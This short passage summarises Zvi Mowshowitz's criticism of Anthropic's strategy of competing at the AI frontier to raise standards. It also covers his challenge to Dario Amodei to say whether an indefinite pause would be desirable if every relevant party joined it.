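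Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic's strategy of leading by example. He argues that competing at the frontier to raise standards also pushes rivals to build more powerful systems sooner, and that the standards Anthropic sets are far too low to justify this. He also thinks Amodei hasn't made clear what he would do if others agreed to stop. Amodei argued against a full pause on the grounds that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that it is possible to build it safely. Only the first reason depends on rivals. Mowshowitz wants him to say, as the blogger Scott Alexander has requested, whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. If Amodei says yes, his objection is the replacement argument, which a conditional promise could in principle answer. If he says no, Anthropic would continue even if all its rivals stopped.
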